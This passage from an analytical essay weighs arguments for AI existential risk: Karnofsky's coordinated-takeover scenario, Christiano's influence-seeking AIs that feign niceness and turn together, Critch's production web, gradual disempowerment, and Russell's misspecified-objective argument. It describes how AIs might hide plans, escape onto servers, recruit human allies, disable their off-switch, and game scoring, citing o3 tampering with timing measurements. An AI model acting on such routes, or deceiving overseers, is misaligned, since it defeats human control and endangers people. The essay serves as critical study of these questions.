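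Critch and Krueger also suggest that an AI could manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, and they cite the role Hitler's words played in bringing about the Holocaust. This shows how much harm human-level persuasion can do. But the Allies defeated Nazi Germany, so Hitler wasn't prepotent by Critch and Krueger's own definition.

Their remaining example, "technological autonomy", is hardly less demanding. It means doing new research better than the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. Bostrom's superintelligence has to excel in more fields, but he compares it only with the best individual brains.

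Critch and Krueger think a prepotent AI would probably kill us unless people had taken great care to prevent this. Humans need a particular range of temperatures, breathable air, water and complicated food, while machines can work under the ocean and on Mars. They say that an arbitrarily chosen prepotent AI would most likely be as deadly as an arbitrarily chosen planet. This is a good reason for care, but companies don't choose AIs arbitrarily, as Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows illustrates. Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would be enough, and they don't claim that catastrophe is likely.

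### What the extra intelligence was for

A vastly superior AI could presumably organise its copies, outthink its opponents and find a way to act in the physical world. A human-level AI might not be able to do any of this, so Karnofsky needs separate premises about each ability.

He assumes that the AIs would coordinate, asking readers to imagine that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. On how they would do it, he says only that they would have many ways, such as emailing one another. He is open about this assumption, since he wanted to show that AIs could win if they tried, and left the question of why they might try for later posts. Still, *Some thoughts on AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* fairly objects that his argument needs the whole population of AIs to coordinate fluidly, perhaps superhumanly. If the coordination has to be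 superhuman, his argument depends on some of the superior intelligence he meant to do without.

An example that Yudkowsky used against Chollet also counts against Karnofsky here. Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people in a single game of chess, although they discussed their moves online and had four chess masters guiding them. Yudkowsky took this to show that human brains combine inefficiently because speech is slow. AI copies might combine much better, since they can exchange information faster and start with the same training, but Karnofsky's arithmetic can't establish that they would.

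The copies would also have to keep their plans secret. Karnofsky compares them to a population on the verge of revolution, which mostly avoids attacking until it sees a real chance of winning. Humans sometimes manage this, so it doesn't require superintelligence. But if each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away, about 300 would. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of this kind and doubts that they would make people stop using AI. He may be right, but this is a prediction about how people would react, like the claim that they would ignore warnings during a slow takeoff.

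Speed is another possible substitute for superior intelligence, though it helps less than one might expect. Yudkowsky imagined running AI researchers' brains 1,000 times faster, with computers to work on but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI research might then go only 50 times faster. If a share *s* of the work can't be sped up, the overall gain is

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/1000)

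and a gain of 50 means that *s* is about 2%. If half the work consists of waiting for cells to grow, the overall gain is less than two, however fast anyone thinks. Kelly's complaint about "thinkism" is therefore much stronger for an AI that needs a new biological weapon than for one that needs better software.

The AIs would still need access to the physical world. Karnofsky admits that people could attack the places where most of the servers are, so the AIs would need property that is safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies with promises or threats and have them rent servers, or stay on a company's own computers while appearing to do its work. From such a "headquarters" they could make money, develop weapons and have factories build robots with hidden back doors. Much of this would be easier if people already relied on AI to run companies, robots and military drones.

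Karnofsky thinks keeping the number of AIs small wouldn't necessarily help. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", meaning that the world would be full of computers on which a single escaped AI could copy itself. His argument therefore doesn't require people to have handed over the economy, but it does depend on computer security staying poor and the early copies escaping notice. None of this is far-fetched, but each step could fail, and a much cleverer AI would be more likely to get through them all.

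### Is any level of intelligence enough?

Collier goes further and doubts that even a superintelligence would be sure to win. In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she calls taking over the world a "two-place function", meaning that success depends on the world as well as on the AI. She sees no IQ at which a system becomes capable of world domination. In her view, AIs across a huge range of abilities would exceed human experts but couldn't defeat humanity single-handed, and the outcome would depend on how people respond, perhaps with the help of other AIs.

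Biology is her main example. An AI may lack the data it needs to design a weapon, and its simulations may not be accurate enough to replace experiments. The biologists she asked were extremely sceptical that anyone could do the bioengineering in the takeover stories without many rounds of real experiments, which are slow to set up. She suspects that prediction and persuasion have similar limits. She also asks why every copy of Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, should stay perfectly aligned with the others throughout the takeover.

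The usual answer is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would get around the obstacle by needing fewer experiments, tricking people into doing them, or thinking of something that hasn't occurred to us. Any of this might be true, but if the same answer is available for every obstacle, no obstacle can count as evidence against the argument. Yudkowsky comes close to this answer in his reply to Chollet, where he asks whether an AI couldn't "eat the stock market" or solve protein folding. He is right that human failures don't prove that an AI would fail too, but that leaves open whether it would succeed.

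Protein folding is a good test case. By 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of most proteins accurately, so betting against AI there was a mistake. But it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. An AI can get past such an obstacle if the data exist, and anyone who says it will get past the next one should explain where the data will come from.

Definitions can hide the same difficulty. Harms takes the book's title to refer only to a superintelligence that has the wrong goals and is strong enough to defeat humanity. Such an AI could take over the world, but we still have to ask how likely anyone is to build one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance of an AI much smarter than any human, and a 50% chance that such an AI could defeat us. The chance of an AI that could defeat us is then 40%. Calling only that AI "superintelligent"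 or "prepotent" makes it able to defeat us by definition, but the chance that anyone builds it is still 40%.

Collier's objection is strong against anyone who thinks an AI victory is guaranteed, but weaker against Karnofsky, who says only that AIs *could* win. Her two-place function also depends on the world, which may change in the AI's favour. If companies automate their laboratories and factories, an AI will have fewer people to persuade and can run more experiments. The outcome then depends on how much people hand over to AI, and there is no reason to assume they will stop in time.

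### Evidence from current models

Tests of current models give some evidence that dangerous abilities can arrive before superintelligence. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that leading models could carry out multi-step attacks on simulated computer networks. None of these models is superintelligent, meaning much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. The results support Critch and Krueger's point that an AI doesn't have to be good at everything to be a threat. They also fit Kelly's view that intelligence has many dimensions.

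An attack like that on a real hospital or power company could do serious harm. It could also be a step in Karnofsky's scenario, since the AIs in it have to break into computers and stay there. But they would also have to coordinate in secret, obtain weapons or robots, and hold out against people trying to stop them. Success on a simulated network is little evidence that they could do those things.

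## Does the case need a single AI that takes over?

The 300 million AIs in Karnofsky's scenario act as a team, so together they fill the role of the single superintelligence in the classic argument. Other writers have argued that people could permanently lose control even if no AI or team of AIs tried to seize it.

### What the single AI explained

In the classic argument, a single AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Adamczewski traced to a sudden jump in capability. That advantage explains both how people lose and why they can't recover. Anyone who drops the single AI from the argument has to explain both in some other way.

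Bostrom did consider worlds in which no single AI takes over. He called a world order with one top decision-maker a *singleton* and one with several competing powers *multipolar*, and he thought a slower takeoff made a multipolar outcome more likely. *Superintelligence* has a chapter on how a multipolar world could go wrong. Digital workers that can copy themselves cheaply drive wages below what a person needs to live on, so people without capital depend on charity. In the bleakest version, the economy flourishes but no conscious being is left to enjoy it, which he called "a Disneyland without children". However, his argument that doom is the default outcome didn't rely on these multipolar scenarios.

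Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about one AI, but *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes them as adding, "It doesn't have to be just one AI that gets smart enough." They say there could be thousands around the world, all waiting for the day when a change of strategy would succeed militarily. Their book's online supplement calls it a hard call whether a single AI will dominate. Allowing for many AIs changes little in the argument besides their number, because thousands of AIs waiting for the same day are still acting together. It also requires a new premise, that AIs would find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people.

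### Christiano's two failures

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a two-part catastrophe with no mastermind in either part. The first part starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can test hundreds of messages to find out which ones get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use trial and error to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

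As AI makes institutions better at hitting their targets, the targets diverge from what people wanted. For example, police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints, and investors grow rich on paper while their advisers manipulate them. For a while people notice and choose better targets. Eventually the systems become too complicated for anyone to understand, so people have to rely on AIs to fix them, and those AIs also pursue measurable targets. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree, at any one time, that things have gone wrong.

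The second part is about AIs that seek influence. Such an AI would do well in training, because doing well is a good way to gain influence. Developers can't remove these AIs just by picking the ones that seem nice, because seeming nice then becomes the best strategy. Christiano says he doesn't know how common they would be, but he finds it very plausible that they would appear by default. They do useful work until society depends on so many of them that it couldn't recover if they all failed. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few of them to stop behaving as intended, which worsens the crisis and leads others to do the same. He also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

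A later review of the essay calls this the treacherous turn "piecemeal across Society". It requires many AIs to fail at about the same time, but they don't have to plot together. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a thousand AI systems run essential services and each has a 1% chance of turning on its users in a crisis. If the chances are independent, about ten systems turn, and people can probably cope. If all thousand share one hidden flaw, there is a 99% chance that none turns and a 1% chance that they all do.

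Christiano expects the AI systems to fail together because their incentives all change at once, when people can no longer recover. This is plausible, but an AI that acts too early reveals itself, so each has a reason to wait until it is confident that others will act. Christiano concedes that any precise story of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true, and relies only on the general pattern.

### Critch's production web

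Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, blames a process rather than any AI. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. He thinks competition between companies works much the same way.

In his main story, companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated ones start trading materials, construction and robots with each other, until this "production web" needs nothing from outside. It sells people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can prove in court that it does any harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, their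 facilities are well defended and people can't live without them. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating rather than losing the companies' business. Both versions end the same way. He concludes that aligning or shutting down particular AIs may not be enough, and that someone would also have to reduce the competitive pressure. But every version assumes that governments eventually fall behind, so the retellings don't test that assumption. He also acknowledges that competitors have sometimes tried to outdo each other on safety.

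One reader asked where a company that was aligned with its shareholders would go wrong. It would automate everything and trade with the web, but it would still be working for people who need oxygen. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives are opaque and came out of training without anyone choosing them, so the story relies on misaligned AIs. It could perhaps do without them if each company did only a little of the damage, as with ordinary pollution. Then the question would be why governments couldn't regulate this pollution as they have regulated other kinds.

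He also describes a faster scenario that doesn't require misaligned goals. Two hostile countries build systems to detect an attack, with orders to retaliate by annihilating the enemy. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. It makes no difference whether a machine or a misinformed officer launches the weapons. This could happen, but the danger comes mostly from the threat of annihilation, which countries can make without AI.

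### When nobody needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) assumes neither a sudden jump in AI capabilities nor any coordinated attempt by AIs to gain power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't work without people. In the US, for example, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

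If AIs do the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and most of their power as consumers and strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but the companies that gain from replacing them can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Firms and governments that insist on keeping people in charge lose out to those that put AIs in charge.

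Every AI in this account could be doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions isn't enough. They point out that even the worst regimes of the past depended on human workers and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs.

Oil states are a partial test of this account. Some governments that rely on oil revenue treat their citizens badly, which fits the account. Norway's government doesn't, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens to work. So we don't know whether good institutions would survive once nobody's work was needed, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen such a society.

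### Decisive and accumulative paths

Kasirzadeh distinguishes catastrophes by how they happen, not by how many AIs are involved. On the decisive path, the catastrophe is one abrupt event. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe requires this kind of "single decisive event". On the accumulative path, smaller harms wear down society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

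Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, and criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise make dangerous pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilisation by itself, but each makes the others harder to deal with. She compares the process to the failure of one power station cascading through an electrical grid.

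Many of these harms come from people misusing AI, so her account doesn't need misaligned AIs either. Her argument is weaker when it moves from a collapse to a permanent collapse. Engineers usually get a failed grid working again, so the comparison shows how a shock can spread but doesn't explain why the survivors couldn't rebuild.

The table lists what each account puts in place of the single AI.

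| Account | Competitive pressure | Failure to coordinate | Failures that come together | No way back | Misaligned AIs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, measurable targets | Countries that slow down fall behind | People push for reform in the wrong directions | Not needed | AIs resist large repairs | Yes |
| Christiano, influence-seeking | Makes it expensive to rely less on AI | Nobody pays for precautions without a clear warning | Essential | The AIs are too capable to remove | Yes |
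| Critch, production web | Drives the whole process | Countries loosen their rules to attract business | Not needed | People depend on well-defended facilities | Yes, as he tells it |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Drives the whole process | Companies use wealth to weaken political resistance | Economy, culture and state drift together | People have lost their bargaining power | No |
| Kasirzadeh | Contributes, through hasty automation | Trust and public debate have broken down | Essential | Society is too fragile to recover | No |

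### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He treated AIs as agents in the economist's sense, people you pay to act for you. Because you can't see everything your agents know and do, they can get more than you would otherwise have to pay them, and economists call the extra "agency rents". Hanson thought it plausible that if AIs became twice as useful, they would take about twice as much in rents, which would still leave people better off.

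Hanson read Christiano as predicting that the rents would grow until people were far worse off than before, and he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency to support this. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when, for example, they can hide more or results are noisy, but not that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Hanson suggested that a twelve-year-old king isn't obviously worse off with cleverer ministers. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses.

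Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether he expected AIs to take enormous rents. He said he didn't. He thought AIs might take ordinary rents and make people richer, but would also become a rival power with growing influence over the future. The harm would come later, from how they used that influence. Economic models of agency measure how much an agent can extract, not what it does afterwards. In such a model, a bodyguard's wages could be normal even if he later used them to buy a gun and shoot his employer.

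Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIs hold 1% of the world's wealth and that their wealth grows by 10% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. After about 70 years, the AIs hold more than half. By then everyone else is nearly eight times as rich as at the start, so they would never have felt that they were losing.

Carlier and Davidson also found that the literature was less relevant than Hanson had suggested. After a long search that included asking specialists, they found only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that courts can enforce contracts, which may be false if the agent is stronger than the police. Regents have deposed young kings, but a reader of that debate pointed out that this counts against Hanson only if ministers overthrow child kings more often than adult ones.

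So Hanson's objection doesn't refute Christiano, but the reply doesn't show that Christiano is right. AIs can grow rich only if they can keep what they earn, in practice if not in law, and at first their owners will take most of it. Competition between AIs that are easy to copy could also keep the rents small. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson had read the essay reasonably, since parts of it do suggest that people end up poorer. Garfinkel separately questioned the first part of the essay, because people have pursued measurable targets more and more intensively since the Industrial Revolution and life has improved on the whole.

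### Why wouldn't people put it right?

The accounts give several reasons why people might fail to stop these catastrophes, even though they take years and happen in public. In Christiano's account, people are getting richer, and even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. In Critch's, governments can't close the production web without a civil war against the people who depend on it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AIs to 100 billion employees who do all the work. By the time you want to take back control, you have nobody to replace them, and together they are strong enough to stop you.

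That explains why people can't act late, but not why they don't act early. The usual answer is that whoever acts first loses to competitors. How much they lose depends on the difference in growth rates. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. If the one that doesn't restrict AI grows by 10% a year and the more careful one by 7%, the first economy will be twice as large as the second after 25 years. That is a serious disadvantage for the careful country, but many countries have survived next to a neighbour twice their size. If the rates are 30% and 7%, the careful country falls that far behind in under four years. So the slower AI progress is, the less reason there is to think that competition will overwhelm everyone who is careful with AI.

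Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group model only the feedback that makes things worse. He thinks they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people usually organise against changes that frighten them. People can also react before the damage occurs. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, even if its finances were sound. Fear of AI could similarly change politics before the most capable systems exist.

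This isn't quite fair. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond by watching them more closely, and Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate. But in both accounts the opposition loses, and Jedlička is right to ask why it should always lose. He still expects the conflict over AI to be dangerous, so he doesn't conclude that we are safe. His objection is a reason to think a quiet slide into powerlessness is less likely, but we can't infer much from it about the total risk.

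### Does a slow loss of influence count as existential?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people live well on investments or government payments, but AIs make the economic decisions and most of what the economy produces is for AIs. In *absolute* disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to survive. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose what resources are used for. Christiano similarly told Carlier and Davidson that people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth.

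If relative disempowerment is permanent, it is a permanent loss of human control, so it falls within the AI risk case. But it may not be as bad as extinction, since most people alive today have almost no influence over the world economy and don't consider their lives a catastrophe. One reply is that other humans have that influence now, and voters can sometimes take it away. But someone who cares mainly about whether people live good lives will still think that being powerless but comfortable is much better than dying.

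People who were powerless but comfortable could later lose their income too, for instance if AIs stopped respecting human property, but that would be a further step. If there were a 40% chance of relative disempowerment, and people also lost their income in a quarter of those cases, the chance of absolute disempowerment would be 10%. If a writer then gave the risk of "existential catastrophe" as 40%, many readers would think of the outcome that has a 10% chance.

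The speed of the loss shouldn't matter. Ord's definition excludes catastrophes that build up from many events, but a civilisation that collapses for good over fifty years is no better off than one that collapses in a day.

### If alignment worked

Christiano presents both of his failures as results of not solving the problem of making every AI do what its makers intend, so a solution would remove most of the danger he describes. His second failure is the classic argument with one premise replaced. AIs with the wrong goals still make a treacherous turn, but there are many of them, and society's dependence on them gives them the power that a decisive strategic advantage would give a single AI. Proponents can fairly say that this is the same case and that it never needed a single AI, provided they add the premise that the AIs will fail together.

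Even if AIs were obedient, the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain, because obedient AIs could still replace workers, voters and soldiers. Much of the danger that Kasirzadeh describes would remain too, since criminals and governments could give those AIs harmful orders. These arguments differ from the classic one but reach a similar conclusion. They don't require AIs to have goals that conflict with ours, so the chance of such goals doesn't limit the risk they describe, and that risk adds to the total. But they don't repair the classic argument if a critic has refuted one of its premises, and the dangers they describe need different remedies, such as protecting people's political and economic influence.

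Kelly and Chollet expected many machines to become part of human society with none of them in charge, and they found this reassuring. All these accounts of AI risk start from the same expectation, so rejecting a takeover by a single AI doesn't answer them. Kelly's point that work in the physical world is slow does count against these accounts, because the delay gives people more time to organise.

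In 2020 Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that many of the newer arguments for AI risk amounted to a couple of recent blog posts, and that he wouldn't want to direct millions of dollars based on those alone. Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh have since worked out their versions of these arguments in much more detail. They make a good case that people could lose control without a takeover. To show that this is likely, they would need evidence that competition usually defeats organised opposition, even when the opponents have decades to act and their own survival is at stake.

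## What does the misspecified-objective argument say?

Stuart Russell blames the way engineers design AI, whereas in most other accounts without a takeover by one AI, the cause is competition. Engineers give a machine an objective and then make it as good as they can at achieving it. If the objective leaves out something people care about, improving the machine can make the result worse. This misspecified-objective argument is the best known of the shorter versions of the AI risk case, and it assumes neither a fast takeoff nor a single AI that seizes control.

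### From Edge to *Human Compatible*

Russell gave a short form of the argument on the website Edge in November 2014, during a discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier, a computer scientist, thought that fear of AI was a religious idea expressed in technical terms. He imagined a cheap, 3-D-printed drone that could kill someone. He argued that the problem would be the drones, whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sent them out, and that worrying about the AI was a distraction. Pinker, Kelly and the roboticist Rodney Brooks also took part in the discussion.

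Russell (2014) began his reply, *Of myths and moonshine*, with a story from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and a day later Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. The story is a warning against declaring a technology impossible. It doesn't show that AI would be dangerous, and Russell didn't claim that it did. He thought a convincing argument that the chance of disaster was more than infinitesimal would be enough, without proof. He complained that other contributors were answering bad arguments, such as ones about machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil, and ignoring better ones by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He was therefore restating what he saw as the strong part of the classic argument, not offering a replacement.

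AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces Russell's brief restatement of the argument. The concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A high-quality decision is one that scores well by the machine's own utility function, and Russell saw two problems with that. The function may not match human values, which are very hard to define, and instrumental convergence will apply to any sufficiently capable system.

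Over the next few years he added examples. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides for a talk, Russell (2019) quoted Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because his food did too. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a household robot that is asked for a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house, and cooks the cat. To illustrate the second problem, Russell used a robot that fetches coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch.

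In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls this mistake the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. The model works well for chess, where "win" completely states what the programmer wants. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) predicted that the model would become less and less tenable as AI moved into the real world, where complete objectives are hard to write.

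The book does discuss an intelligence explosion, but as a possibility. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review by Robin Hanson, quotes Russell as saying that if an explosion comes before people can control slightly superhuman machines, they will have no time left and "the game would be over". Russell evidently thinks a fast takeoff would make catastrophe much more likely, but he also sees a serious danger without one. Hanson describes him as wanting to start work even eighty years ahead.

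### The argument in steps

Russell doesn't number his premises, but one can set them out like this:

1. People give AI systems their objectives, and cannot specify completely and correctly what they want.
2. A system that is good at achieving an incomplete objective will sacrifice things the objective leaves out whenever that helps.
3. Almost any objective gives the system reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources.
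4. AI systems will eventually make better decisions than people, so people won't be able to foresee everything such a system does, or stop it.
5. Therefore, if AI research succeeds in its present form, the result could well be catastrophic for humanity.

The orthogonality thesis underlies the first two premises. Russell treats it as a fact about engineering, because learning algorithms accept any reward signal. He points out that making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

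Brooks had objected, much as Pinker did, that a program clever enough to subvert human society would surely understand that it was causing people problems. Russell agrees that it might, but replies that if its objective leaves those problems out, they are "none of its concern". That leaves open whether engineers could make the program care about what they meant once it understands.

Nothing in the list requires unlimited intelligence. Russell puts the objection that intelligence can't be infinite among those that "hardly merit refutation". He takes Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions more seriously. He replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees would be no safer from people as a result.

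Premise 4 still requires AI that is much better than people at making decisions. When critics say "we can always just switch it off", Russell replies that a superintelligent machine will have thought of that and taken precautions. He compares trying to switch it off to trying to beat AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". The comparison works if the machine is as far ahead of us in the world at large as AlphaGo is at Go. It gives little reason to think we couldn't switch off a machine that is only somewhat better than us, or better in only some respects.

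The strength of his conclusion varies too. In 2014 he argued that catastrophe is possible. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes, he goes further and writes that all it takes is "a highly competent machine" and people who specify their preferences imperfectly. Nobody can specify them perfectly, so on a literal reading a highly competent machine would be enough to cause catastrophe. The five steps support the first conclusion much better than the second.

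### Uncertainty as the remedy

Russell thinks the fault lies in giving machines fixed objectives. On a slide about such machines, he writes, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" He would instead build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, and that learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off.

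Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it first lets the owner switch it off, and the owner knows whether the plan is good or bad, the bad outcome becomes 0 and the expected value rises to 7, so the robot does better by not disabling the switch. A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 gains nothing from the switch, and loses expected value if the owner might press it by mistake.

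So Russell argues that advanced AI is dangerous if it has a fixed objective, not that it must be dangerous. A designer could answer his argument by finding another way to make the machine accept correction. His remedy also depends on the machine having sensible beliefs. If it became wrongly certain about what its owner wanted, it would again disable its off switch.

### Why an omitted variable goes to an extreme

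The technical part of Russell's 2014 reply is about a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If we care about one of those variables, we may hate the solution.

For example, the objective of a program that plans delivery routes might count only the time each delivery takes. Because fuel has no weight in the objective, the program will burn any amount of it to save a second, stopping only when there is no more time to save or the tank is empty. The qualifier "often" is needed because a variable that has no effect on delivery times can stay where it was, and the program will protect the tyres, since a burst tyre causes a delay. The problem arises when something the objective omits competes for resources with something it rewards.

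How much harm a misspecified objective does depends on what it leaves out. Suppose a machine divides 10 units of some resource between two goods, *x* and *y*, and its designers reward it only for *x*, so it puts everything into *x*. Suppose also that the true value to people is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of either good is worth less than the one before. The best division is five units each, worth 4.47. The machine's division is worth 3.16, a loss of 29%, which people would dislike but survive.

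If the true value is instead ln *x* + ln *y* (ln is the natural logarithm), the best division is still five units each. But ln *y* falls without limit as *y* approaches zero, so the loss is unbounded.

| Units of *x* and *y* | True value if √*x* + √*y* | True value if ln *x* + ln *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 and 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 and 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 and 0 | 3.16 | No lower limit |

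The designers make the same mistake in both columns. In the first, *y* is something like variety in one's diet, which is pleasant but dispensable, while in the second it is more like oxygen. The logarithm exaggerates the harm of running out of *y*, since even extinction may not be infinitely bad, but the same point holds for any large enough penalty.

In the second row, where some rule guarantees a single unit of *y*, the outcome is tolerable in both columns even though the machine's objective is still wrong. So proving that an objective is misspecified isn't enough to tell how bad the outcome will be. We also need to know which variable is missing, how much people depend on it, and whether anything stops the machine from using it all up.

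### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective is certain to make people worse off. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, getting more of one attribute means giving up some of another. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The robot then gradually changes the world until its objective is as high as it can get.

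The first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still convert a little of a missing attribute into something its objective rewards. This needn't be a disaster. In the square-root example, people can live with the minimum of *y*, which is zero.

The main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective is a disaster. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either physically impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are roughly enough for this, provided that the benefit of adding more of an attribute, per unit of resources used, shrinks towards zero as the attribute increases. Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough to do serious harm. If both conditions hold, then for any level of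 welfare, however low, people will end up below it if a missing attribute can fall far enough. The result doesn't depend on how the robot optimises or on which attributes the designers include, so long as they leave something out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends posts to users. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, varied content and the well-being of the community. They reward the system only for revenue and engagement because the other two are harder to measure. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. It eventually falls whichever two of the four they reward.

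Russell also uses social media as an example of harm that misspecified objectives are already doing. He says that algorithms built to maximise clicks learned to manipulate people's preferences, with "disastrous consequences for democratic systems". The example is not clear-cut, because maximising clicks may be the right objective for a company that mainly wants revenue. In that case the harm falls on everyone else, as it does with pollution, and a perfect method for specifying the company's objectives wouldn't prevent it.

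The theorem is a strong result about a robot that nobody supervises. It describes what "eventually" happens to people who choose an objective once and never change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then relax these assumptions and find that people can benefit from the robot. If the robot leaves the missing attributes unchanged, any progress on its objective is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because the designers may not know all the missing attributes.

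People can also keep revising the objective. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. If it never wastes any, and gives up one attribute only to get more of another, people can make steady progress by always rewarding the attributes that matter most to them at the moment. This progress is no longer guaranteed once too many attributes matter equally. If the robot both accepts revisions and leaves alone the attributes missing from the objective, the process ends in the best possible state.

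In this model, people can revise the objective only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react and doesn't interfere with their attempts to redirect it. These are very nearly the conditions that would be missing according to the classic argument. Russell's third premise is a reason to expect interference, but none of his premises is about speed.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a different mistake, in which designers reward a means to their goal as well as the goal itself. People value money, for instance, mostly for what they can do with it, but may carelessly reward a machine for obtaining it. The paper proves, for a simple example, that even a slight error of this kind can lead to severe misalignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward for reaching the real goal is 100, but a machine can reach it only once every 50 steps, an average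 of 2 per step. If the designers mistakenly add a reward of 5 for every step spent on the means, the machine gets more reward by spending every step on the means and never reaching the goal, even though the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the proper one. This would be worrying if the means were money or influence. How often real rewards contain such errors is an empirical question.

### Do trained systems exploit their objectives?

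The standard early example of a misspecified objective comes from a video game. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, described an AI they had trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and they assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The AI found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The mistake did no harm because it happened in a game.

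Recent systems do the same thing with real work. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported how often frontier models cheated on automatically scored programming and research tasks. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, where it could see how the scoring worked, and in under 1% of its runs on a larger and more varied set. When asked to make a program run faster, it sometimes tampered with how the time was measured instead. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user had wanted, it answered no. This is some evidence for Russell's reply to Brooks, since the model could recognise the problem and had gone ahead anyway.

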